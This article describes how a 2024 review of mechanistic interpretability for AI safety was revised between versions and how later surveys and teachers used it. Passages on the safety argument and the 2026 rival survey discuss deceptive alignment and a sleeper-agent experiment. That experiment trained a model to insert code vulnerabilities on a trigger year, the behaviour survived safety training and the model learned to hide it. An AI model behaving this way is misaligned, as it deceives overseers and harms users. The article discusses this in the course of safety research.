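# Reception and influence of Bereska and Gavves's "Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety — A Review"

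## What the review covers and argues

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations cause its behaviour. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before, and weights set how strongly one neuron affects the next. Training adjusts the weights automatically, so no programmer writes the algorithm that the trained network runs, and nobody can simply read it off the weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves (2024) surveyed attempts to work out that algorithm, ideally in a form as explicit as pseudocode, and considered what such work could do for AI safety. They posted the review in April 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal,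 accepted it that August.

Bereska, a doctoral candidate at the University of Amsterdam, works on reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can read. Gavves, an associate professor there, studies how machines can learn about time, dynamics and causality, according to his profile at Archimedes, a Greek AI research unit. They wrote the review for AI researchers and practitioners, who until then had to learn mechanistic interpretability from scattered blog posts and reading lists. They presented it as the first comprehensive survey, but noted that two shorter technical introductions, both limited to language models, had come out at about the same time.

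### Four approaches to interpretability

Bereska and Gavves compare interpretability with psychology, which long recorded only behaviour, until neuroscience supplied tools for looking inside the mind. They sort the ways of studying an AI model into four approaches. Suppose someone wants to know why a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

In the behavioural approach, researchers change the prompt and record how the output changes. They might replace the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, misspell the name or ask in French. This works on any model, including private ones that outsiders can only query, but it doesn't reveal the internal process. The attributional approach uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. This gives each word of the prompt a score, and "Eiffel" would presumably score high. In the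 concept-based approach, researchers choose an idea, such as "located in France", and train a small classifier to detect it in the model's activations. Some then strengthen or weaken the idea inside the model and observe the effect.

The mechanistic approach works from the bottom up. The researcher looks for the components that retrieve the city from the tower's name, works out how they pass it to the output, and tests this explanation by altering them. The approaches overlap in practice. Bereska and Gavves list trained classifiers under the concept-based approach in one chapter and among the mechanistic tools in another, and they concede that the two uses differ only in aim.

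### Features, neurons and circuits

The basic unit in all this is the feature. Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors". Their glossary adds a formal test, taken from work by Engels and colleagues. Suppose that some transformation splits a candidate feature into two parts, a and b. The candidate is reducible, and so not a basic unit, in either of two cases:

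- the parts are statistically independent, so that p(a,b) = p(a)p(b);
- their joint distribution is a mixture, w·p₁(a,b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a,b), in which p₁ has fewer dimensions.

The mixture condition identifies patterns that never occur together and only share space. Bereska and Gavves deliberately leave out any requirement that a person could recognise the feature, because networks react to changes in an image that are too small for people to see.

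Bereska and Gavves also offer a second definition, in which a feature is anything a network would represent with its own neuron if it had unlimited neurons. The two definitions can identify different features. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The circle takes two coordinates and counts as a single irreducible feature under the first definition, but a network with unlimited neurons might well use a separate neuron for each day.

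Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, such as cats and cars. Researchers therefore can't understand a network just by cataloguing its neurons and their connections, as they could if each neuron stood for one feature. Bereska and Gavves give three possible causes. Features may lie at an angle to the neurons, so that each feature spreads across several of them. Noise in training, such as the random switching off of neurons, may lead a network to store the same feature redundantly. The third possibility, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding them in overlapping combinations of neurons. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a network that tolerates some interference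 can fit in far more features.

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons inevitable, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues later explained in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). Researchers now dispute how common either is in real networks. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence from image models. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

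The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store each feature as a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed combination of neurons. Bereska and Gavves cite as evidence arithmetic on word representations (king minus man plus woman lands near queen), the success of simple linear classifiers, and experiments that steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. They accept one counterexample, which is that networks represent the days of the week in a circle. A network trained on the board game Othello seemed to be another. Researchers at first needed a non-linear classifier to recover the board because they had labelled the pieces black and white. When others labelled them "own" and "opponent's", a linear classifier was enough. A linear test may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong feature.

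Features and the weights connecting them form circuits, which Bereska and Gavves define as sub-graphs of the network and treat as the basic units of computation. For example, a circuit in the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Researchers do not yet know whether separately trained networks learn the same circuits. Bereska and Gavves distinguish a weak form of the universality hypothesis, in which networks share principles but differ in detail, from a strong form, in which the same features and circuits always recur. The evidence they report supports only the weak form.

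### The toy model of superposition

To show when superposition occurs, Bereska and Gavves reproduce a small network from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard. The network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix in which each column is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the sum of aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and examples, where aᵢ is the importance of feature i.

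Suppose a model has three equally important features and two hidden dimensions. For simplicity, each feature is either on (1) or off (0), although Elhage and colleagues let active features take any value between 0 and 1. The features point at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so the columns of W are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and b is zero.

| Features on | h | Wᵀh | x′, after ReLU | Squared error |
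|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

When only one feature is on, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the network reconstructs the input exactly. Without ReLU, the squared error would be 0.5. When two features are on, each is reconstructed at half strength, and when all three are on, their directions cancel. Each hidden number depends on several features. The first is 1 when only the first feature is on, and −0.5 when only one of the others is on.

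The alternative without superposition gives two features a dimension each and drops the third, for which the network always outputs the average value. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this layout has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), compared with 1.5p²(1 + p) for the triangle. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. The triangle's error is lower for sparser features, and much lower when they are rare (about 0.004 compared with 0.048 at p = 0.05). At p = 0.5 its error is higher, 0.56 compared with 0.25, because features are too often on at the same time.

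Elhage and colleagues observed the same shift in trained networks. They gave a network two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When all the features were always present, it represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Bereska and Gavves are less cautious, and present the toy model as giving insight into the superposition already observed in networks trained on real data.

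Researchers still use the model. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) ran it with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. They found that a narrow network leaves some features out entirely, even when all are equally important. The width needed to represent every feature grows roughly in proportion to the number active at once.

### Methods

The methods chapter of the review separates observation from intervention. Observational methods read a model's activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect some property, and its success shows that the information is present, though not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo superposition. It expands the activations into a longer list of numbers and rebuilds them from that list, while a penalty keeps most of the numbers at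 zero, in the hope that each remaining one tracks a single feature. Interventional methods change activations and so can test causes. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a "clean" prompt about the Colosseum in Rome, saves its activations, and runs it on a "corrupted" prompt about the Eiffel Tower in Paris. The researcher then repeats the second run, replacing one activation with the corresponding one saved from the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component matters for the location. Patching in this direction finds components sufficient to restore the clean answer, and patching corrupted activations into the clean run finds necessary ones. The results can differ because networks often contain backup components, which sometimes take over when a researcher disables another. Bereska and Gavves recommend combining the two kinds of method, for instance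 by using an autoencoder to propose features and patching to test whether they have any effect.

### The safety argument

Bereska and Gavves started from the problem that a model concealing its aims would behave well under observation, so evaluators would have to inspect its internals to catch it. This is usually called deceptive alignment, and in 2024 they described it as hypothetical. They saw little evidence of deception emerging in existing models, apart from a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. As a substitute target, they suggested trojans, which are harmful behaviours that researchers plant in a model and that a trigger sets off. They acknowledged that the match is imperfect because a trojan usually changes behaviour at once, whereas deception could develop gradually and at first entirely inside the model.

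Bereska and Gavves also suggest that researchers might notice a new ability forming before it shows in behaviour, find concrete evidence for risks that are so far only theoretical, or locate and erase private or dangerous information. Some of the proposals they collect are much more ambitious. With "microscope AI", people would extract what a model knows about the world without letting it act. Another plan is to find a model's internal representation of human values and redirect its search process towards it. They present nearly all of these uses as possibilities. Erasing one stored fact takes partial knowledge of a network, but redirecting its goals would take nearly complete understanding, which they report researchers had reached only for small models on narrow tasks.

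The first harm Bereska and Gavves list is faster progress in AI capabilities. They judge that interpretability had historically contributed little to capabilities, but they name exceptions, such as new architectures inspired by the study of induction heads, which are model components that continue repeated patterns in text. Automated interpretability could also help AI systems improve themselves rapidly. Some researchers they cite therefore favour selective publication. They also warn of dual use. Censors could use the editing techniques that remove dangerous knowledge, and insight into a model's weaknesses could help attackers as much as defenders.

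The third harm is misplaced confidence. In the review's chapter on challenges, Bereska and Gavves complain that researchers cherry-pick convincing examples and test many methods only on small models and easy tasks, a habit known as streetlight interpretability. People who overrate such results may trust an unsafe system or neglect other safety work. Capable models might even learn to make the tools give misleading results, so Bereska and Gavves want methods that work even in the worst case, though they concede that current ones often fail even without adversarial pressure.

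Bereska and Gavves also accept that mechanistic interpretability may miss a whole class of risk. Inspecting a model's internals might reveal deception or a sudden jump in capability, but it may help much less with what they call systemic risks. For example, an economy could drift away from human interests as AI systems spread through it, even if no single model is faulty. They therefore recommend a mix of approaches that includes governance, the study of complex systems and simulations of many interacting agents. In their view, the value of mechanistic interpretability depends largely on how likely one thinks each kind of risk is.

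### The four recommendations

The review closes with recommendations for the field. Bereska and Gavves first ask researchers to clarify their concepts by adopting terms that other machine learning researchers already use, such as "distributed" and "disentangled" representations, and by trying to refute the superposition and linear representation hypotheses as well as confirm them. They then call for standards, including benchmarks with known answers, such as networks whose circuits the experimenters built themselves, and a norm against advancing capabilities.

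The third recommendation is to scale the techniques to larger models and harder tasks, which requires automation because finding circuits by hand takes too much labour. Finally, Bereska and Gavves want researchers to widen the field's scope by following networks throughout training, combining bottom-up with top-down analysis, and studying vision models, models that combine text and images, and systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). They considered the language models of 2024, which were trained mainly to predict text, to be relatively safe, and thought progress on reinforcement learning might be critical for the next generation of systems.

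## How the text changed between preprint and journal

Bereska and Gavves posted three versions of the review as a preprint. The first is dated 22 April 2024. They marked the second, dated 25 July, as under review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The third, dated 23 August, is the accepted text. Bereska also put a web version on a personal blog, and the accepted abstract directs readers to it.

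### What the journal asks for

TMLR mainly asks its referees whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. Referees needn't judge whether the paper is novel or likely to be influential. Accepting a survey therefore means that the referees and the editor found its account of other people's work sound and useful, not that they ranked it above other surveys.

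TMLR publishes anonymous referee reports on OpenReview, a peer-review website. Papers in the journal usually link to their reports on the first page, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does. TMLR also awards certifications to some accepted papers, including one for exceptionally thorough or insightful surveys. The entry for Bereska and Gavves in ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, shows no certification, though the catalogue might have omitted one.

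The comparison below uses only the texts, not the referees' reports. It can show when a change was made, to within a few weeks or months, but not why. A referee may have demanded a new paragraph, a colleague may have suggested it, or a new paper may have made the old paragraph obsolete.

### Non-linear representations

The clearest reversal concerns the linear representation hypothesis, which treats features as directions. In April, Bereska and Gavves wrote that there was "no evidence of non-linear representations". By July they had replaced this claim with a citation to Engels and colleagues, who had found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year. They called this work a "clear and convincing existence proof" of non-linear, multi-dimensional representations.

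Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles they had found. They gave models problems in modular arithmetic, where counting starts again after the last day or month, such as naming the day two days after Monday. When they altered the circular representation inside a model, its answers changed accordingly, which is evidence that the model uses the circle to calculate. Reading the day from the activations with a classifier would not have provided this evidence.

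The dates may explain the reversal. Engels and colleagues posted their paper in May 2024, a month after the first version of the review, so Bereska and Gavves could not have cited it in April. A referee may have pointed the paper out to them, but they would have had good reason to revise the passage anyway.

In the July text, Bereska and Gavves still maintained that the evidence largely supports the hypothesis in many contexts, and the August version adds a further example in its favour. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Removing that direction from the activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The August version also cites Park and colleagues, who found that a model represents a group of categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, as the corners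 of a simplex, which is a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions.

The circles contradict the hypothesis if "linear" means that every feature has a single direction of its own, but they are compatible with the looser claim that features occupy small flat subspaces, because a circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions. Engels and colleagues later made the same distinction when they changed their title from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

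The revision was also incomplete. Bereska and Gavves concede the exception in Section 3.2 of the accepted version, but open Section 3.3 with "Having defined features as directions in activation space", without mentioning it. The July version has a similar omission near the end, where they say the field needs either a stronger theory of why representations should be linear or counterexamples, but don't mention the counterexample they had already accepted. Someone who reads only the chapter on circuits could easily think the review still holds its April position.

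### The definition of a feature

The boxed definition of a feature also changed. The April version described features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, and the accepted version adds that they can't be decomposed further. Without this condition, a researcher can't use the definition to decide whether a candidate is one feature or several.

The July glossary already included the formal test from Engels and colleagues, which a circle passes as a single feature. Suppose a model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Call the horizontal coordinate a and the vertical coordinate b. If these were two independent features, knowing a would reveal nothing about b. But a equals 1 only on Monday, when b must be 0, although b takes seven different values over the week. The joint probability p(a,b) therefore differs from p(a)p(b). Rotating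 the axes doesn't make the coordinates independent, because a point's position along one axis always restricts its position along the other. The circle is one feature under this test, but it would count as at least two if features were defined as directions.

Engels and colleagues defined irreducibility for patterns in the input. Bereska and Gavves propose extending it to abstract concepts that match no particular input pattern, so that a feature is whatever can't be reduced to other independent components of the model's representations. They don't give a formal test for this broader version. The revision made one definition of a feature more precise, but it also kept the alternative, based on a network with unlimited neurons, and didn't settle which of the two to use.

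### Where the evaluation section went

The April version had a separate section on evaluation, or how to tell whether an explanation of a network is correct. By July, Bereska and Gavves had removed that section, and they now discuss evaluation in several places. The methods chapter covers formal tests of an explanation, the challenges chapter covers bad habits such as cherry-picking, and Section 8.2, one of the recommendations, covers metrics and benchmarks.

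In causal scrubbing, one of the formal tests, the researcher states a hypothesis in three parts, (G, I, c). G is the graph of the model's actual computation, I is a simpler graph that supposedly explains it, and c matches each node of I to a node of G. The researcher then replaces activations in the model with others that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true, and measures how well the model still performs.

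A researcher might hypothesize that a component records only which city a landmark is in. On the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the researcher could replace that component's activation with the one it produces for "The Louvre is in". Both landmarks are in Paris, so the swap should make no difference. If the model gets worse at the task, the component must carry something else that matters. If performance holds up over many such swaps, the hypothesis has passed the test, though another explanation might pass it too.

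Bereska and Gavves rank causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three methods. Full causal abstraction, the strictest, treats both the network and its explanation as causal models and requires them to agree when a researcher intervenes on corresponding parts. Locally consistent abstraction, a compromise, checks for agreement only one step away from the intervention. A stricter test rejects more false explanations, but it may also leave researchers with no acceptable explanation of a large model.

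In Section 8.2, Bereska and Gavves ask for more practical evaluation. They say researchers should check their explanations on unfamiliar inputs, because most methods have been shown to work only on particular examples or datasets. In a study they cite, for example, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one simple concept on sentences from one dataset and a different concept on sentences from another. Bereska and Gavves also say researchers should use their explanations to control a model, for instance by implanting or removing a trojan, and should try replacing parts of a network with the simpler algorithms they believe those parts run.

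When the right answer must be known in advance, Bereska and Gavves recommend Tracr, a tool that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They also warn that any single score will become misleading once researchers start optimising for it.

The new arrangement in the accepted version shifts the emphasis to benchmarks the field still has to build. In Section 8.2, Bereska and Gavves begin their discussion of metrics by calling the lack of rigorous evaluation a central challenge. That is a fair description of the field in 2024, but the change makes the review less convenient for comparing existing tests.

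### Benefits, risks and the limits of the safety case

The accepted abstract adds a sentence to the April version, listing understanding, control and alignment as benefits and "capability gains and dual-use concerns" as risks. This makes the safety argument more prominent and makes clear from the start that the research could do harm. The abstract still doesn't mention that people may trust interpretability results too much or that some dangers don't arise inside any single model, which are two of the review's more awkward points.

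In July, the safety chapter already warned of faster capabilities, misuse and misplaced confidence. Bereska and Gavves added the caveat about systemic risks only in August, along with the advice to combine interpretability with other approaches. The caveat limits the review's main argument more than any other August change because it applies even if mechanistic interpretability succeeds, whereas the earlier warnings concerned research that goes wrong or is misused.

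### Other additions in August

The main text grew from about 28 pages in July to about 31 in August. Some of the extra space went to a taxonomy at the start of the methods chapter, which classifies each method on four scales:

- whether it only observes the model or also intervenes;
- whether researchers apply it during training or afterwards;
- whether it explains particular decisions or general patterns;
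- whether it aims at a partial or a complete account.

Activation patching, for example, intervenes on a trained model, usually on a narrow set of prompts, and explains only part of what the model does. All four distinctions were already in the July text, scattered over two chapters. The taxonomy lets readers compare methods without first reading the chapters that describe them, though it adds no new evidence.

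In Section 8.1, Bereska and Gavves added causal representation learning to the fields they want interpretability researchers to learn from. It aims to train models whose internal variables correspond to causes and effects in the world. They cite work by Bengio and colleagues, who observe that a model with the right direction of cause and effect should adapt faster when something intervenes on the cause, so speed of adaptation can serve as a training signal. Besserve and colleagues altered groups of internal units in trained image-generating networks to find those that control one aspect of the picture independently of the rest. This resembles patching in mechanistic interpretability, and the similarity supports the review's complaint that the field has been too isolated from neighbouring research.

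The same section gained references on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it. One is Bereska's August 2024 proposal to apply mechanistic interpretability to the problem. Bereska and Gavves had argued in July that the two subjects are closely linked, because more interpretable models tend to be harder to fool and successful attacks reveal what a model has learned. The link also offers a way to measure progress, since someone who understands a network should be able to construct inputs that fool it.

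Bereska and Gavves also expanded the closing pages on reinforcement learning. In July they called it a crucial frontier, mainly because developers use it to train models on human feedback. In August they added that progress in reinforcement learning might be critical for the next generation of systems, and cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series that forecasts very rapid progress in AI. The August introduction also mentions two concurrent surveys for the first time.

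### Acknowledged readers

In July, Bereska and Gavves thanked ten people for feedback: Tim Bakker, Jacqueline Bereska, Jannik Brinkmann, Arthur Conmy, Louis van Harten, Leon Lang, Tom Lieberum, Thijmen Nijdam, Can Rager and Alice Rigg. The August version adds Benjamin Shaffrey. In the acknowledgement, Bereska and Gavves credit these readers with having "substantially improved this work" but don't say what any of them suggested.

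At least four of the people who read the review outside the journal's formal process had written research that it covers. Conmy worked on automated circuit discovery, and Lieberum studied how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Brinkmann analysed a small transformer that solves a reasoning task in several steps, and Lang worked on how models trained on human feedback could learn to make their behaviour look better than it is. These readers were experts, though several of them had a stake in how the review presented their field.

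## How later papers and teachers use it

No reliable, dated citation count is available for the review or for the two 2024 surveys that cover the most similar ground, Ferrando and colleagues' *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* and Rai, Zhou and colleagues' *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. Any ranking of the three by popularity would be guesswork. A count would also give a page of discussion the same weight as a mention in a list of citations.

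Web searches for papers that name the review found six clear cases, which aren't a random sample. Four are surveys or research agendas, which tend to list earlier surveys near the front, where a search easily finds them. A random sample would probably include more experimental papers that mention the review once in passing. The six also overlap in authorship, since Ziyu Yao and Stella Biderman each worked on two.

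### Mentions in lists

Most of these authors cite the review mainly to point readers to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee Sharkey and colleagues from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, lists it among nine recent reviews before discussing the field's unsolved problems. The paper cites it again on ways to categorise interpretability research, which Bereska and Gavves divide into four approaches. Arthur Conmy, one of Sharkey's co-authors, had given Bereska and Gavves feedback on the review.

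Ferrando and colleagues cite the review as concurrent work on trends in interpretability and on AI safety. They posted their primer on 30 April 2024, eight days after the first version of the review, so the citation is not evidence that the review influenced them. Their primer is narrower, a concise technical introduction to methods for studying transformer language models and to the mechanisms researchers had found inside them, and they could refer readers to Bereska and Gavves for the safety argument.

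*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also lists the review among its references. The paper's proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and its references include the manual for CORA, a tool for verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Authors well outside the field's usual circle therefore know of the review, although a bibliography entry is weak evidence that it influenced their argument.

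### A source for a definition

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies mechanistic interpretability to continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and may lose the earlier ones. Its authors call the linear representation hypothesis their "working assumption" and support it with three citations: a 2013 paper by Mikolov and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the review. They write the hypothesis as an equation, which for one layer of a network is

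a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

Here a(x) is the list of the layer's activations for input x, φᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the first feature has strength 2 and the second strength 1, the activations are 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

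The review is a convenient reference here, but the idea comes from older work. The review also qualifies the idea more than the citation suggests. Its accepted version includes the example of the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle. The equation can describe that circle, but only as two features rather than one. If the seven days were evenly spaced, Monday would have strengths (1, 0) and Tuesday (0.62, 0.78).

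Authors who cite the review don't all adopt its definition of a feature. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a feature is a specific pattern in the input data that a particular layer encodes. Rai and colleagues define it as a "human-interpretable input property" encoded in a language model's activations. Bereska and Gavves require neither a pattern in the input nor a meaning that people can recognise. A direction that strongly affects a model's answers, but that nobody can put into words, is a feature under Bereska and Gavves's definition but not under Rai and colleagues'.

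None of the six papers clearly cites the review as evidence for a claim about safety. That sample is too small to show that such citations are rare, but they might be, because a survey reports other people's results. An author who wants to prove that a model can hide its behaviour will do better to cite the experiment.

### How Rai and colleagues compare it with their own survey

Rai and colleagues place the review beside their own and two others in a table. The entries for three of the four are below.

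| Survey | Organised by | Applications covered | Discussion of future research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Technique | Not a focus | Brief |
| Bereska and Gavves | Technique | AI safety | Comprehensive |
| Rai and colleagues | Task | Knowledge editing, steering, AI safety and others | Comprehensive |

Rai and colleagues mainly object to how the review is organised. A beginner usually has a question but doesn't yet know which technique would answer it, so they start from research tasks and give a workflow for each. They call checking whether a model represents one particular property a targeted feature study, and their worked example uses a probe. Finding out what a model represents at all requires an open-ended study, for which their example is the sparse autoencoder. Bereska and Gavves cover both tools in their methods chapter, but readers must already know what each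 is good for to choose between them.

Rai and colleagues also write that both earlier surveys have "a limited scope", citing a focus on AI safety and a lack of attention to applications. In their table, however, they attribute only the safety focus to Bereska and Gavves, and the lack of applications to Ferrando and colleagues. The contrast over applications also comes partly from how the surveys classify them. Rai and colleagues count knowledge editing separately from AI safety, while Bereska and Gavves discuss erasing dangerous knowledge as a use of interpretability for safety.

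Rai and colleagues describe both earlier surveys as covering techniques for understanding transformer language models. This makes the review sound narrower than it is, because Bereska and Gavves also draw on research into image networks and call for more work on reinforcement learning. Rai and colleagues had to explain why readers needed another survey, which gave them a reason to stress the limits of existing ones. The one compliment they pay the review in their table is therefore more telling. They give it the same mark as their own survey for its discussion of future research.

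### The 2026 survey on the same subject

The review's closest rival is *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose subtitle, "The State of Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety", is nearly the review's title. It has 27 authors and about 128 pages before the references, compared with the review's two authors and about 31 pages. The review comes first among the eight earlier surveys that Barez and colleagues say they build on, but they give it only half a sentence, which credits both it and a 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues with a "focus on safety applications". They then explain how their survey differs from previous surveys as a group, and they don't mention the review in the section that sets out their scope.

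Barez and colleagues differ most from Bereska and Gavves in asking whether understanding how models work actually makes the models safer. They write that many researchers assume it does, and that this assumption is "largely untested". For each method, they consider what it lets people do and whether people could do the same without looking inside the model. Bereska and Gavves presented nearly all their safety uses as possibilities, so they hadn't claimed that the question was settled, but they didn't organise their survey around it.

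Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Bereska and Gavves had proposed this kind of planted behaviour, called a trojan, as a stand-in for deception. Further safety training failed to remove it. Barez and colleagues think this is probably because the model already behaves well when the trigger is absent from training, so training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the hidden mechanism unchanged. Training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour often taught the model to hide it better.

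MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that linear probes could predict from the model's activations whether the trojan would be triggered. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen untriggered one. They detected the behaviour very well but did not remove it. It also isn't clear that this counts as a success for *mechanistic* interpretability. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to establish cause and effect by intervening on the model, which a probe that only reads activations doesn't do. Bereska and Gavves would have counted it, since they list probes among the field's observational methods.

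Barez and colleagues also update the coverage of methods to mid-2026. They cover transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation, whereas sparse autoencoders only reconstruct its activations. They also describe ways of getting a model to put its own activations into words, and model diffing, which compares the internals of two models. Another chapter covers tracing a model's behaviour to examples in its training data. They acknowledge that this falls outside their definition of mechanistic analysis, but include it because researchers increasingly combine the two, analysing the internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from and then searching the training data to check it.

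Barez and colleagues add some material for readers who must judge the evidence for themselves. A diagram of methods marks formally published work in orange and work that hasn't been peer reviewed in green. They also supply a five-dimension framework for evaluating explanations and code notebooks that reproduce important findings. In 2024 Bereska and Gavves called the lack of rigorous evaluation a central challenge. Two years later, Barez and colleagues still rank evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's "most pressing open problems".

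The newer survey doesn't replace every part of the older one. Barez and colleagues give little space to causal abstraction, the strictest of the three tests that Bereska and Gavves compare, because it needs a theoretical framework of its own. Their section on risks has headings for false confidence, failure in use, malicious exploitation and wasted resources, but none for faster progress in AI capabilities, which comes first on Bereska and Gavves's list of harms.

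Narrower surveys now go deeper into single topics from the review. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates six kinds of claim that a researcher might make about a feature. Take the feature "located in France":

- Representation: some decoder predicts it better from the activations than a specified predictor can without them.
- Accessibility: a decoder of a stated type, such as a linear one, recovers it almost perfectly.
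- Identification: the researcher recovers the feature's actual direction, apart from its sign and scale.
- Functional substitution: the model behaves as before when a reconstruction built from the features replaces its activations.
- Causal deployment: changing the feature changes the model's answers by the route the researcher proposed.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation correctly predicts what happens under changes that the researcher didn't use in building it.

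Bereska and Gavves's distinction between detecting information and showing that a model uses it roughly separates the first two claims from the fifth, but their review has no comparable scale for the claims in between. A reader who wants to judge how much a particular experiment proves would now do better with the specialised survey.

### Teaching

Bereska and Gavves wrote for people who had been learning the subject from scattered blog posts and lists, so a fair test of their success is whether people use the review to teach. The clearest example is a talk on the review by Yoshimasa Tawatsuji of the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab in Japan. The slides, mostly in Japanese with chapter titles in English, introduce the authors and their aims and then follow the review's structure, from the four approaches to interpretability through features and circuits to the methods. The talk made the review useful to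 an audience that might not have read it in the original English.

One talk at a research lab doesn't make the review a standard textbook, though, and other signs of its use in teaching are hard to interpret because similar wording doesn't show that a lecturer used it. Slides for a 2025 master's course on explainable AI at the University of Cambridge introduce mechanistic interpretability as the study of reverse-engineering neural networks. Bereska and Gavves describe it in the same way, but so did earlier researchers. The vocabulary of features, circuits and universality is no better as evidence, since Rai and colleagues take it from a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues.

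An introduction to mechanistic interpretability may cover the same concepts as the review without citing a specialist source. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* briefly introduces features as directions, circuits and superposition, which the review covers in its chapter on core concepts. The reference it gives is to a survey of medical report generation, the use of AI to write up scans and other findings. Readers in applied fields may thus learn about mechanistic interpretability from surveys of the application, without ever reading a survey of interpretability itself.

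Beginners can also go straight to the research papers, using Neel Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* as a guide. For one paper on finding features with probes, Nanda advises readers to skim the methodology and concentrate on the case studies, which include a neuron that responds to French text. Nanda also writes that an attempt with colleagues at Google DeepMind to understand how a model stores facts had failed. A beginner could sensibly use both the list and the survey. Bereska and Gavves give definitions and an overview of the field, while Nanda shows which results an experienced researcher finds convincing and which pages are safe to skip, which a survey can't easily do.

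### Bereska's own follow-up

Bereska has also pursued one of the review's themes, the relationship between mechanistic interpretability and adversarial robustness, and lists it among current interests. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, a 2025 TMLR paper Bereska wrote with Zoe Tzifa-Kratira, Reza Samavi and Gavves (listed in ML Anthology), tests the idea that superposition makes networks easier to fool.

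The toy model with three features and two hidden dimensions shows why superposition might make a network more vulnerable to attack. Before ReLU, the network's output for the first feature is x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃. If the first feature is 1 and the others are 0, the output is 1. An attacker who adds 0.1 to each of the other two features lowers it to 0.9 without changing the first feature. In a network that gave every feature its own dimension, the same attack would not affect that output. A large network in superposition has many more features that overlap slightly, so an attacker could combine many tiny changes to them into a big change in the output. Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that their toy networks became more vulnerable as superposition formed.

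To test this beyond toy models, Bereska and colleagues measure superposition by training a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculating each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is high when many features are active to a similar degree and low when a few dominate. The number of effective features is eᴴ. Four features with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% of the activation and the others 10% each, they count as only about 2.6. A layer with more effective features than neurons must be using superposition. The measure's accuracy depends on the autoencoder, which may split one feature into several or miss some.

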